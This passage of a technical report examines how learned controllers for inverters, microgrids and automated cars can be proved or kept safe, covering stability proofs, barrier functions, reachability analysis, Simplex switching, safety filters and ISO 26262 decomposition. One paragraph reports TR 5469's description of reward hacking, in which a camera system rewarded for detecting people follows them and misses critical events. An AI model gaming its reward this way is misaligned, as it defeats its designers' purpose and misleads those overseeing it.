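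Much of the process still works for a controller. An inverter manufacturer can define the input space, trace each requirement to a hazard and monitor units in the field. *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025) points out that the specification has relatively little purely automotive content and recommends it to other industries, such as rail and nuclear power, as an interim solution. The same reasoning applies to power equipment, which has no equivalent.

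The performance measures do not carry over to controllers as easily, because a controller's action changes what it measures next, whereas a detector's mistake in one frame does not alter the next frame. Suppose a driving network copies a human driver's actions correctly 99% of the time and brakes slightly late the other 1%. Late braking brings the car closer to the vehicle ahead than the human driver ever came, so the network has no training examples at that distance and its next action may be worse. Scoring each decision separately does not measure this effect. A requirement that does might be that an inverter returns the voltage to within 5% of its rated value ten seconds after any disturbance in a stated range, without oscillating.

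The data requirements also change. A controller trained by reinforcement learning produces its own data by acting in a simulator, so developers would have to set requirements for which feeders, loads and faults the simulator includes and how closely these match real ones. Balancing the data is also harder, because the controller's own actions determine which situations it encounters. As it improves, it gets into trouble less often, so its data include fewer examples of recovery.

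TR 5469 discusses reinforcement learning in two short passages. The first covers reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The Bureau of Indian Standards gives the example of a camera system rewarded for detecting people, which follows them around and misses critical events elsewhere. A separate system that checks the claimed rewards could counter this. The second passage warns against letting a controller explore at random while connected to a dangerous process. Both warnings are sound, but they concern training and don't help an assessor decide whether a finished policy is safe enough.

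## What can be proved about a learned controller

A formal guarantee covers every case that meets its assumptions, not only the cases someone tested. Researchers mainly use four methods to obtain one for a learned controller:

| Method | What the engineer supplies | What a successful proof establishes | What limits its scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output bounds | The network and a set of inputs | The output stays within stated bounds for every input in the set | The size of the network and of the input set |
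| Lyapunov function | The controller, a model of the system and a suitable function | The system returns to its operating point after a disturbance | Finding the function and checking it at every state |
| Barrier function | The same, plus a definition of "safe" | The system never leaves a safe set | Finding the function and checking it at every state |
| Reachability analysis | The controller, a model, the starting states, the disturbances and a time span | The system avoids unsafe states during that time | The number of state variables and the length of the time span |

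Output bounds describe only the neural network. The other methods also need equations for the grid or vehicle, and their results hold only for systems that behave as the equations describe.

### Bounds on a network's output

For a network f and a set S of inputs, the aim is to prove that

l ≤ f(x) ≤ u for every x in S.

For example, an engineer might want to prove that a volt-var network absorbs reactive power at every voltage from 1.04 to 1.06, not only at the few voltages tested in a laboratory.

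The simplest way to bound a network's output is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose the voltage v lies between 1.04 and 1.06, one unit computes A = v − 1.00, another computes B = v − 1.02, and the output is 10A − 10B, which is always 0.2. A lies between 0.04 and 0.06, and B between 0.02 and 0.04. Treating A and B as independent gives an output between 0 and 0.4, which is correct but loose, and the looseness usually grows with every layer. A better method, linear bound propagation, keeps track of how each unit depends on v, so v cancels and both bounds are 0.2.

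A unit that cuts off negative values has a bend at zero. If its input could be positive or negative, the tool has to enclose that bend between straight lines, which loosens the bounds again. When the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the tool splits the problem into one case where the unit is on and one where it is off. Splitting on thirty units can produce about a billion cases. The tool ends with a proof, a counterexample or no answer in the time allowed.

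### Why a steep volt-var curve can make the voltage oscillate

Output bounds do not show what happens when the controller's output changes its next measurement. The simplest case is a volt-var inverter, which measures the voltage v at each step and sets its reactive power to q = f(v), where f is a decreasing curve with steepest slope L. In a linear feeder model, the next voltage is ṽ + Xq, where ṽ is the voltage without the inverter and X is the reactance, which sets how much the voltage changes per unit of reactive power. With X = 0.1, absorbing reactive power equal to the inverter's full rating lowers the voltage by 0.1, or 10% of nominal.

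Let v* be the voltage at which the loop can rest, so that v* = ṽ + X f(v*). Subtracting this from the equation for the next voltage gives

v_next − v* = X [f(v) − f(v*)].

Because the curve is never steeper than L, it follows that

|v_next − v*| ≤ LX |v − v*|.

Each step multiplies the deviation by at most LX, so deviations shrink if LX is below 1. The default IEEE 1547 curve has a slope of 0.44/0.06, or about 7.3. With X = 0.1, LX is 0.73 and the loop settles. With X = 0.2, LX is 1.47 and the proof no longer applies.

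An inverter can also apply only a fraction a of the correction at each step:

q_next = q + a [f(v) − q].

The deviation is then multiplied by 1 − a(1 + sX), where s is the average steepness of the curve between v and v*, somewhere from 0 to L. This factor stays between −1 and 1 if a(1 + LX) is below 2. For X = 0.2, a must be below 0.81. The table follows the voltage at an inverter that uses the default curve, on a feeder where the voltage would otherwise be 1.06:

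| Step | X = 0.1, full correction | X = 0.2, full correction | X = 0.2, half the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.060 | 1.060 | 1.060 |
| 1 | 1.031 | 1.001 | 1.031 |
| 2 | 1.052 | 1.060 | 1.038 |
| 3 | 1.036 | 1.001 | 1.036 |
| 4 | 1.048 | 1.060 | 1.036 |
| Final value | 1.043 | none | 1.036 |

In the middle column, the inverter absorbs so much that the voltage falls into the deadband. The inverter then stops absorbing, the voltage returns to 1.06, and the cycle repeats forever.

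Real inverters usually respond more gradually. One that updates ten times a second and takes five seconds to make 90% of a correction applies about 4.5% of the remaining correction at each update. The condition then allows LX as high as 43, which fits EPRI's finding that oscillation is very unlikely with the default curve.

With many inverters, X becomes a matrix, because each inverter changes its neighbours' voltages as well as its own. Gupta and colleagues use the condition ‖AX‖ < 1, where A contains the inverters' slopes and the norm ‖·‖ measures how much a matrix can amplify a set of deviations. Two identical inverters at the same point, each with X = 0.1, have a combined value of 0.2, so they can oscillate together at full correction even though either would settle alone. *Real-Time Local Volt/VAR Control Under External Disturbances with High PV Penetration* (2017) finds that inverters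 on long rural lines, especially near the far end, are more prone to instability and need gentler slopes.

### Carrying the proof over to a learned curve

The derivation used only two facts about the curve: it decreases, and it is never steeper than L. It therefore also covers a neural network with those properties, however many corners the network's curve has. Yuan, Cavraro and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stable Local Volt/Var Controllers for Efficient Network Operation*, build both properties into the network. Apart from a cap at the inverter's capacity, each network has the form

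N(v) = β + w₁ max(0, v − b₁) + w₂ max(0, v − b₂) + …

with the corner voltages b in ascending order. Beyond each corner, the slope is the sum of all the weights w up to that point. The curve never rises if none of these running sums is positive, and L is the largest of them in size. For the default volt-var curve, the weights are −7.33, 7.33, −7.33 and 7.33. The running sums are −7.33, 0, −7.33 and 0, so L is 7.33. For a network with 1,000 units, the size they used, a computer needs only 1,000 additions. Deeper networks have no such shortcut, and someone has to verify separately that they never rise.

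They trained the networks to copy the solutions of an optimisation that sees the whole feeder, although each finished network sees only its own voltage. They proved that the voltages converge to a single equilibrium from any starting point if a is at most 1 and

a < 2 / (1 + L‖X‖)².

If L‖X‖ is 0.73, this condition allows a to be up to 0.67. For starting points near the equilibrium, their earlier work gave the weaker condition a < 2/(1 + L‖X‖), which allows full correction at this value. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a controller that fails them may still be stable. The stricter condition allows full correction only if L‖X‖ is below 0.41, whereas extending the single-inverter argument to many inverters requires only that it be below 1.

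The proof assumes that the feeder model is linear and that loads and solar output stay constant while the voltages settle. To test the linear assumption, Yuan and colleagues simulated a 37-bus feeder with five solar generators using the full power-flow equations, and the controllers behaved as the theory predicted. They also found that limiting the slope enough to guarantee stability at full correction made the networks worse at copying the optimal solutions. Using a smaller a avoids most of this tradeoff. In *Constraints on OPF Surrogates for Learning Stable Local Volt/Var Controllers* (2023), where the curves also depend on each inverter's present reactive power, the calculated limit on a for one design was 0.7916, and the simulation used 0.79.

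### Lyapunov functions and a learned frequency controller

A Lyapunov function generalises the shrinking deviation to systems with many variables. It is a function V of the system's state that is zero at the operating point and positive everywhere else nearby. If

V(next state) − V(present state) < 0

everywhere in a region around the operating point except at the point itself, the system returns there after a small enough disturbance. For the inverter, V can be the squared deviation (v − v*)², which each step multiplies by at most 0.73², or 0.54.

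Continuing disturbances may keep the state from ever reaching the operating point, but a similar proof can show how close it stays. If fluctuating loads shift the inverter's voltage by up to 0.002 at each step, the deviation eventually stays within 0.002/(1 − 0.73), or about 0.0075.

*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to wind turbines that support a microgrid's frequency. When load suddenly rises, a turbine can briefly supply extra power from the energy in its spinning rotor. An optimiser given the size of the disturbance calculates the best response in advance, and a network learns to copy that response from four local measurements.

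In a preliminary experiment, a linear controller trained only to copy the expert kept the first dip in frequency within the limit, but then the frequency began to diverge. Adding a stability constraint to the training fixed this. A linear controller still could not copy the expert's responses to disturbances of different sizes, so the researchers used a neural network.

A stability proof for the neural network controller can use a Lyapunov function of the form V(x) = xᵀPx, where x holds the four measurements and P is a matrix. If each unit's output lies between two known straight lines through the origin, the stability condition becomes a matrix inequality that standard software can solve, though its size grows with the number of units. Training alternates between copying the optimiser and satisfying the inequality. It stops when the results of these two steps agree within a tolerance, so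 an engineer should check the inequality again with the final weights.

The inequality guarantees that a linear model of one diesel generator and one wind turbine returns to its operating point once the disturbance is over, but not that the frequency stays above the 59.5 Hz safety limit. The evidence on that limit comes from detailed simulations of a 33-node microgrid with two diesel generators and three wind turbines. After a disturbance of 0.75 megawatts, the frequency fell to about 59.35 Hz without the learned controller and about 59.5 Hz with it. In the simpler linear model, some disturbances pushed the frequency slightly below the limit even with the controller. The stability proof does not cover the detailed simulation's deadband, which sets very small controller outputs to zero, or the second learned controller included in one case.

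### Barrier functions for staying within limits

Proving that a system stays within a limit requires more than checking that it is within the limit now. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 8), or 25 metres, to stop. If it is 20 metres from a stopped vehicle, it has not hit anything yet but can no longer avoid a collision by braking.

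A barrier function b takes this into account. For the car, it could be the gap minus the stopping distance, which gives −5 metres here. The safe set contains all states where b is zero or more. If the car, grid or other system starts in the safe set, it stays there as long as

b(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) b(present state)

holds at every step, where γ is a fixed number above 0 and at most 1. The right-hand side can never be negative, so b never becomes negative either. Schoellig and colleagues give a more general form, in which γ need not be constant.

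For a voltage that must stay between 0.95 and 1.05, a natural choice is b = (v − 0.95)(1.05 − v). At 1.04, b is 0.0009. With γ = 0.5, b must be at least 0.00045 at the next step, so the voltage can rise to about 1.045 at most. The largest allowed step toward a limit shrinks as the voltage gets closer to it.

Engineers can prove in advance that a learned controller always satisfies the condition, or enforce it during operation with a safety filter. Either way, they need a valid barrier function, and finding one for a nonlinear system is difficult. A function that seems suitable can fail if, at some state in the safe set, no available control action satisfies the condition. It may also describe a safe set smaller than the true one, so the controller would have to avoid some safe states.

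### Reachability analysis for a braking car

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of possible states forward in time. If R is the set of states the system could be in now, the next set must contain

F(x, π(x), w) for every state x in R and every allowed disturbance w,

where π is the controller and F is the model of the system. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state before time T, the system is safe until T. The sets usually include some states the real system can never reach, because exact sets are too hard to calculate. The analysis can therefore miss a proof for a safe system but cannot wrongly prove an unsafe one safe, provided the model and the stated disturbances are correct.

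Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 39 to 41 metres from a stopped vehicle. An output-bound proof shows that its learned controller commands braking of 6 to 8 metres per second squared at every gap up to 41 metres and every speed up to 20 metres per second. The brakes respond within 0.2 seconds. After one second, the car has travelled 16.0 to 18.1 metres and slowed to between 12.0 and 15.2 metres per second. In the worst case, it travels 4 metres before the brakes respond and another 20²/(2 × 6), or 33.3 metres, while braking. It therefore stops within 37.3 metres, at least 1.7 metres short of the vehicle. If the proved minimum braking were only 5 metres per second squared, the car could need 44 metres to stop, and the analysis could not rule out a collision.

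This proof takes the measured gap as its starting point. It does not show that the camera network will detect the stopped vehicle.

Researchers have published reachability studies of road vehicles since at least 2012. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) cites work that uses reachability analysis to check automated cars while they drive.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis computes a close approximation of the largest possible safe set on a grid of states. According to Schoellig and colleagues, the computation required rises exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, four variables need 100 million grid points and six need a trillion. Methods that represent sets of states as simple shapes instead of using a grid can handle more variables, but the shapes tend to grow over time until they touch an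 unsafe state.

### Certificates for two power-system models

*Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) combines barrier functions with reachability analysis for whole transmission systems. The method adds a layer that changes the existing controllers' commands as little as possible when a barrier condition is at risk. The mathematics is harder than in the examples above because a command to a generator's voltage regulator passes through several stages of equipment before it affects the voltage, so the barrier condition has to include up to five successive rates of change.

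Albustami and colleagues prove that frequency and voltage stay within their limits if the system starts inside them and the added layer can always find a permitted command. The proof also assumes that disturbances are smooth and bounded, that no equipment switches or reaches a hard limit, and that commands influence the protected quantities in the same way throughout the region of operation. They checked this last condition at 30 random points near the normal operating point, which does not prove that it holds throughout the region.

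They then tried the method on two standard models, one with four generators and one with 39 buses and ten generators:

| Model and disturbance | Result | Proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Four generators, load rises 2% in 0.4 seconds | Voltages stay at least 0.013 inside their limits for 1.5 seconds | Yes |
| 39 buses, load rises 2% in 0.8 seconds | Frequency stays at least 0.40 Hz inside its limits of ±0.5 Hz for 2.5 seconds | Yes |
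| Four generators, load rises 5% in 0.2 seconds | Voltage and frequency stay within their limits, which the voltage breaks without the added layer | No, simulated |
| Four generators, one disconnects | Frequency still breaks its limit, by slightly less than without the added layer | No, simulated |
| 39 buses, load rises 20% in 2 seconds | The added layer prevents a collapse, but some voltages break their limits | No, simulated |

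The two proofs cover mild events and allow the load to differ from its forecast by only 1%. The researchers first considered a much wider class of disturbances, which limited only how fast the load and its rates of change could vary. That class included a load swing of about 4,000 times the normal load within 1.5 seconds, so they narrowed it to physically realistic disturbances.

The 39-bus proof took about eight minutes. On a 140-bus model, a preliminary step did not finish in a practical time, because the computation it needs grows faster than the number of network equations. Real transmission systems can have thousands of buses.

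The case studies use conventional controllers, although the theory also allows learned ones. One version of the reachability calculation lets the added layer's command take any value within its limits. A proof using this version does not depend on how the layer calculates its command, so it would also cover a learned supervisor with the same limits if the rest of the system were unchanged.

### The size limits of network verifiers

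General-purpose verifiers can help with all these methods. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to turn questions about Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and reachability into output bounds that one such tool, α,β-CROWN, can check. To verify a Lyapunov function V, for example, the tool proves that the change in V is negative for every state in a region.

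α,β-CROWN won the latest annual competition for these tools, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report. It combines linear bound propagation on a graphics processor with the splitting of hard cases. Eleven teams entered 13 tools, compared with eight teams the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The time limits for all the problems in a benchmark could add up to six hours at most, for example 100 problems with 3.6 minutes each.

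The benchmarks included aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The tools could not necessarily answer every question about these networks. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty, because a typical image problem covers only small changes to one picture, whereas a stability or safety proof has to cover every state in which the controller may operate.

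Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, show how quickly this becomes hard. They trained networks to serve as barrier functions for a satellite approaching another satellite, a problem with six state variables. They then used SEEV, a verifier built for such networks, to check each one over the whole state space:

| Barrier network | Result | Time |
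|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 units | Valid | 50 seconds |
| 4 layers of 8 units | Valid | 253 seconds |
| 8 layers of 16 units | No answer | more than 2 hours |
| 16 layers of 16 units | Not valid | 6 seconds |

The third network has only 128 units. The larger fourth network took just six seconds to check because the verifier could stop when it found a violation.

Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, but a processor rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to a limit may be valid or invalid depending on how the software runs the network. The tools can also be wrong. In the competition, an incorrect answer loses 150 points and a correct one earns 10, but the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. For a safety function, it would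 be sensible to use a second verifier and require a margin larger than any rounding error.

### Checking a certificate during operation

Henzinger and colleagues avoid the full check by verifying only the states the system could reach soon. At each step, their monitor calculates a region that contains every possible state over a chosen lookahead period. If the region includes unsafe states, the monitor checks the barrier conditions on the part of the safe set's boundary inside the region. This requires the limits on the controller's commands but no information about how the controller works. If a check fails, the monitor issues a warning and can hand over to a backup controller.

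A positive result provably guarantees that the barrier conditions hold for a chosen warning time h, which for a car could be the time it needs to stop. The proof assumes that the calculated region contains the system's true future, that the verifier is correct, and that each check finishes before the next measurement. The monitor looks ahead by h plus two measurement intervals to allow for its own computing time.

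In the satellite simulations, the monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead, and the control interval was 100 milliseconds. However, the proof requires every check to finish in time, and checks take longer near the boundary of the safe set, so a product would need a limit on how long the slowest check can take.

How often the monitor finds violations also depends on how far ahead it looks. For the invalid network with 16 layers, it found violations in 5 of 323 runs with a four-second lookahead and in 181 with a 20-second one. A short lookahead may leave too little time to react, while a long one covers more states that the system will never reach and can cause unnecessary warnings.

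## Conventional safety layers around a learned controller

Engineers often cannot prove that a whole learned controller is safe, so many designs put a simpler, conventional component between the network and the equipment. This safety layer passes on, changes or replaces each action the network outputs. Engineers can specify, review and test the layer by the usual methods because its task is much narrower than the network's. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an approach in which engineers do most of the verification on the layer, so that a manufacturer can use a controller that could not meet current certification standards by itself.

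### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture consists of a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers first proposed it as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update them during operation, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The backup does not have to do the same job as the learned controller, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. For example, a car's backup controller might only be able to keep the car in its lane and stop it.

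The monitor has to switch to the backup before a limit is broken, while the backup can still keep the system safe. In the traditional design, the backup then stays in control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the network.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system for a solar inverter in a detailed microgrid simulator. The backup is a droop controller, a conventional rule that adjusts voltage in proportion to power. The paper uses a barrier function to prove that this backup keeps the voltage within 3% of 480 volts. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor predicts the barrier function's value one step ahead under the network's proposed action and subtracts the largest possible prediction error. If the result is zero or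 less, the backup takes over.

The monitor never switched to the backup in 100 ordinary runs. The network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the backup, so the layer did not reduce performance while inactive. The researchers then replaced the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. The monitor switched at 492.1 volts on average, about three steps before the voltage would have passed the 494.4-volt limit. They also searched for slightly altered measurements that would mislead the network, and found 19 across three versions of the microgrid. The layer prevented the violation that each of these otherwise caused.

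The proof does not depend on the network, so it remains valid after retraining. It assumes accurate equations and exact measurements, and Damare and colleagues left noise to future work. The average margin at switching was 2.3 volts, and a 0.5% voltage sensor error could be as large as that.

### Changing the action as little as possible

A safety filter corrects the proposed action instead of handing over control. At each step, it solves a small optimisation problem:

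minimise ‖u − u_L‖² over all actions u the equipment can carry out,

subject to b(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ) b(x).

Here u_L is the learned controller's proposal, x is the present state, f is the model that predicts the next state, and b is a barrier function, which is zero or more in the safe set. If u_L meets the condition, it is the solution.

Suppose an inverter holds the voltage at 1.04 by absorbing reactive power equal to 20% of its rating, on a feeder where the voltage would otherwise be 1.06 and X is 0.1. The network then outputs only 10%, which would raise the voltage to the limit of 1.05. With b = (v − 0.95)(1.05 − v) and γ = 0.5, the next voltage may be at most about 1.045, so the filter raises the 10% to 14.7%. It would leave an output of 18% unchanged.

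Sometimes no available action meets the condition. A common remedy, which Schoellig and colleagues describe, is a soft constraint, which lets the filter violate the condition but adds a heavy penalty for doing so. The optimization problem then always has a solution, but that solution may be unsafe. In the driving simulations of *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a supervisor had no admissible action among its candidates at 15 control steps in the final evaluation. No collision followed, but the paper presents this as an empirical result, not a guarantee.

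Predictive filters avoid many such dead ends by checking a whole backup manoeuvre. They allow an action only if the system could still reach a state known to be safe, such as standing still, after taking it.

According to *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), adding a filter to a stable controller may also destroy its stability and create new resting points. For example, a car that should steer around an obstacle might stop in front of it and stay there. Engineers therefore have to analyse the learned controller and the filter together.

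### A car 40 metres from an obstacle

A car travelling at 25 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25²/(2 × 8), or 39.1 metres, to stop. If a stationary obstacle is 40 metres ahead, the car has 0.9 metres to spare, which it covers in 0.04 seconds.

Suppose the learned controller commands a constant speed and the safety layer runs ten times a second. One step later, the gap would be 37.5 metres, less than the stopping distance. A filter whose barrier function is the gap minus the stopping distance, with γ = 0.5, would brake at about 6.5 metres per second squared. A Simplex layer would probably brake at the full 8.

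This assumes that braking starts instantly. If the sensors and computer need 0.1 seconds and the brakes another 0.2, the car travels 7.5 metres at full speed before it slows and needs 46.6 metres in total to stop. If the layer triggers braking at 40 metres, the car hits the obstacle at √(25² − 2 × 8 × 32.5), or 10.2 metres per second (37 km/h). To prevent the collision, the layer would have to act 6.6 metres, or about a quarter of a second, earlier.

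Each further uncertainty adds to the distance at which the layer must step in:

| Assumption, added to those above it | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Instant braking at 8 m/s² | 39.1 m |
| Delay of 0.3 seconds | 46.6 m |
| Up to 0.1 seconds until the layer's next check | 49.1 m |
| Measured gap up to 1 metre too long | 50.1 m |
| Wet road, braking at only 5 m/s² | 73.5 m |

A layer set for the last row intervenes at 73.5 metres even on a dry road, unless it can measure grip. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes the opposite approach, a "last-resort" filter that acts only when the system is about to leave the safe set, and then overrides the driver completely. This filter interferes as little as possible in ordinary driving, but any delay or error that its model omits can make it act too late.

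### Interventions in a simulated roundabout and intersection

In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) tested filters on ten driving policies deliberately taken from an early stage of training. Up to 16 simulated cars drove at once through a real roundabout or intersection layout. Their own filter allows an action only if every car could then brake to a stop along its route without a collision. If the filter finds no acceptable correction, the car brakes.

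| Layer | Collisions per km | Switches to braking per 1,000 decisions | Cars reaching their goal per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | – | 0.87 |
| Best filter that looks one step ahead | 0.25 | – | 1.12 |
| Accept the action or brake | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Filter that looks ahead to a standstill | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

All the one-step filters still allowed collisions, because they sometimes reached states where no available action met their condition. More cars reached their goals with a filter than without one, because a collision ended a car's trip. Making the standstill filter stricter, so that it intervened earlier, reduced the number of cars that reached their goals by 15%, from 1.20 to 1.02.

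The filter changed 13.7% of the policies' actions. After further training with the filter active and a penalty for each correction, it changed 6.1%. When the policies ran without a filter, their collisions fell from 0.89 per kilometre before this training to 0.04 after it.

Xu and colleagues then replaced 1,264 recorded human drivers on the roundabout with the filtered policies. Median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds with no collisions, but the ride was about four times as jerky. The policies also entered through much smaller gaps, sometimes forcing the other car to brake. Human drivers entered ahead of a circulating car half the time when it was 3.9 seconds away, while the policies reached that rate at 1.4 seconds. The filter has no right-of-way rule, so it permits entries that break traffic law as long as nobody crashes.

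The guarantee assumes that every vehicle cooperates and shares its position and route without delay, and that cars move exactly as the model predicts. The simulations included no pedestrians or cyclists.

### Hard limits and protection relays

The simplest layer is a fixed limit. Software can cap a command or its rate of change, whatever the learned controller outputs. A protection relay measures current, voltage or frequency and opens a circuit breaker if the value stays beyond a limit for a set time. Neither needs to predict what the system will do next, so both are easy to test.

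However, limiting the command does not limit its effect. The oscillating inverter in the earlier stability example never absorbed more than 30% of its rating, well below its cap of 44%, yet the voltage kept swinging between 1.001 and 1.060. An inverter's current limit acts more directly, since too much current is what damages the transistors. *Grid-Forming Control with Assignable Voltage Regulation Guarantees and Safety-Critical Current Limiting* (2026) proves that a barrier-function filter can keep the current below its maximum at all times in a model of an inverter that sets its own voltage.

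Designers often combine several forms of safety layer. In Shamseldein's *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026), a learned controller proposes new outputs for 48 generators on a simulated 140-bus grid. The first stage of the safety layer caps each generator's change at 300 megawatts per tenth of a second and checks voltages and line flows. The second stage predicts the grid's frequency over the next second and rejects proposals that would make it fall too far or too fast. When a proposal is rejected, the grid's conventional generation control takes over. But the prediction treats all the generators as one machine, so it cannot detect regions of the grid swinging against each other.

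### Dividing an integrity level

ISO 26262 gives formal credit for this kind of design. Under a procedure called ASIL decomposition, developers may replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones at lower levels, in these combinations (QM stands for ordinary quality management, with no ASIL):

| Original level | Permitted combinations |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | D + QM, C + A, or B + B |
| ASIL C | C + QM, or B + A |
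| ASIL B | B + QM, or A + A |
| ASIL A | A + QM |

Each element must be able to meet the original safety requirement alone. The two must also be independent enough that no plausible single cause disables both and a failure in one does not spread to the other. If they share a processor, for instance, the network must not be able to overwrite the layer's memory or use up its computing time. Two copies of the same software do not qualify, since they contain the same faults. The developer still has to integrate and test the combination at the original level, and the limits on random hardware failures do not change.

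Suppose a requirement that the car must not hit a stationary vehicle in its lane is rated ASIL D. Splitting it into B + B would require a driving network developed to ASIL B, which is very hard to achieve with the standard's software methods. D + QM is more realistic. The network then needs no ASIL for this requirement, but the braking layer, including its sensors and its method of detecting vehicles, must still meet ASIL D.

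IEC 61508 allows a similar arrangement for energy equipment, such as the battery with a separate shutdown function. The hazard analysis then cannot assume a rate of dangerous failures below one per 100,000 hours for the learned charging controller, however well it did in tests.

### When both parts use the same camera

Many cars would fail the independence condition if the driving network and the braking layer both relied on the front camera. When low sun hides a stopped lorry from the camera, the network keeps driving and the braking layer cannot calculate the distance to the lorry because it has not detected it. Running the layer on a separate processor with separately written code does not prevent this failure, since the layer still depends on the same camera.

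A shared cause of failure can make both parts fail together much more often. Suppose, for illustration, that each part misses one stopped vehicle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both parts miss the same vehicle once in a million encounters. If a tenth of each part's misses come from glare that makes both miss, they fail together about once in 10,000 encounters, or 100 times as often.

The standard allows shared parts, but they have to meet the original level. A manufacturer could build the camera's electronics to ASIL D, with checks for frozen or corrupted images. This would not solve the glare problem, which falls under ISO 21448 because the camera has not malfunctioned.

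Giving the safety layer a radar or lidar removes much of the dependence. However, radar can be weak at detecting stationary hazards, because some systems ignore reflections from stationary objects to avoid braking for signs and bridges. Two networks that use different sensors may also share a blind spot if the same people labelled the same drives to train both. The developer has to look for such common causes of failure one by one.

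An inverter has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the volt-var network and the over-voltage trip share a voltage sensor that reads 5% low, the network supplies reactive power when it should absorb it, and the trip acts too late. But a second sensor is cheap, and comparing two voltages is much easier than comparing two interpretations of a street scene.

### When the layer is wrong

A safety layer can only protect against dangers that appear in its measurements and model. In *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026) define an ideal filter that keeps grid frequency within limits but needs central coordination and a model of the grid. Their practical version uses only each inverter's own frequency estimates. It cannot rule out violations, so they calculate how large violations could become, partly from the error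 in those estimates.

Some safety layers are unconventional because they rely on a learned model themselves. *Converter-Grid Interaction Stability Guaranteed Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a battery controller with a projection step that replaces unstable commands with stable ones. A neural network trained on measurements classifies the commands as stable or unstable. The paper reports 100% stability, but an assessor would have to examine this network as closely as the controller.

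False interventions are also hazards. A layer with full braking power can cause the unintended motorway braking that was rated ASIL D in the earlier hazard analysis. If the layer checks for obstacles ten times a second in a car driven for 400 hours a year, it makes 14.4 million checks, and one false alarm per million would mean about 14 sudden stops a year. Requiring several detections in a row reduces false alarms but adds delay, and at 25 metres per second the car travels 2.5 metres in each tenth of a second of delay. Limiting the layer to gentler braking makes a false alarm less dangerous, but at 4 metres per second squared the car needs 78 metres to stop from that speed, even without delay.

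Disconnecting an inverter, the obvious safe response, may breach the ride-through rules. For example, a cautious designer might have the layer disconnect the inverter whenever the voltage stays below 0.90 per unit for one second. But a Category III inverter must stay connected much longer than that at 0.89 or 0.80, and a distant fault that held the voltage below 0.90 for two seconds could make thousands of inverters with this layer disconnect at once.

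A better backup is a conventional volt-var controller that keeps the inverter connected except under the standard's trip conditions or during faults that would damage the inverter. The monitor that switches to this controller must also work correctly during a grid fault, when voltage and frequency are hardest to measure.

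## Why a proof is not yet certification evidence

A mathematician accepts a proof if each step follows from the assumptions, but an assessor must also judge whether those assumptions hold for the product and will still hold in service. According to guidance on the website of ONR, the British nuclear regulator, a safety assessment of software must consider how engineers specified, designed and wrote the code, as well as the verification and testing of the finished code.

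The learned volt-var curve of Yuan and colleagues is a useful example because few proofs about neural networks are simpler. For a single inverter that makes the full correction at each step, the voltage settles if the curve never rises and LX is below 1, where L is the curve's steepest slope and X is the feeder's reactance. An assessor who received this proof would have at least six questions:

| Question | What the proof takes for granted | Evidence that would answer it |
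|---|---|---|
| Does the property address the hazard? | Settling is what matters | A hazard analysis that links each hazard to a proved property or another safeguard |
| Is the grid model right? | One known value of X | Values of X for every switching arrangement the utility uses, and a rule for rechecking them |
| Do the disturbances stay within the assumed set? | Load and sunshine stay constant while the voltage settles | Fast voltage recordings from comparable feeders |
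| Does the installed code match the verified network? | Exact arithmetic and no delay | Tests on the inverter's own processor, measured delays and a checksum of the weights |
| Does the proof tool work correctly? | It has no relevant errors | Tool qualification, or a proof that a separate program can check |
| Did someone independent check the result? | Nothing, since a valid proof is valid whoever checks it | A review by people outside the development team, using a tool that shares no code with the first |

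### A stable voltage can still be too high

A stable voltage settles, but it can settle outside its limits. For example, if strong sun would push the voltage to 1.09 without the inverter, on a feeder where X is 0.1, the default curve gives an LX of 0.73. The proof holds, yet the voltage settles at 1.060, above a limit of 1.05. The curve can keep the voltage within that limit only if the voltage would stay below 1.072 without the inverter, and the stability condition does not check this.

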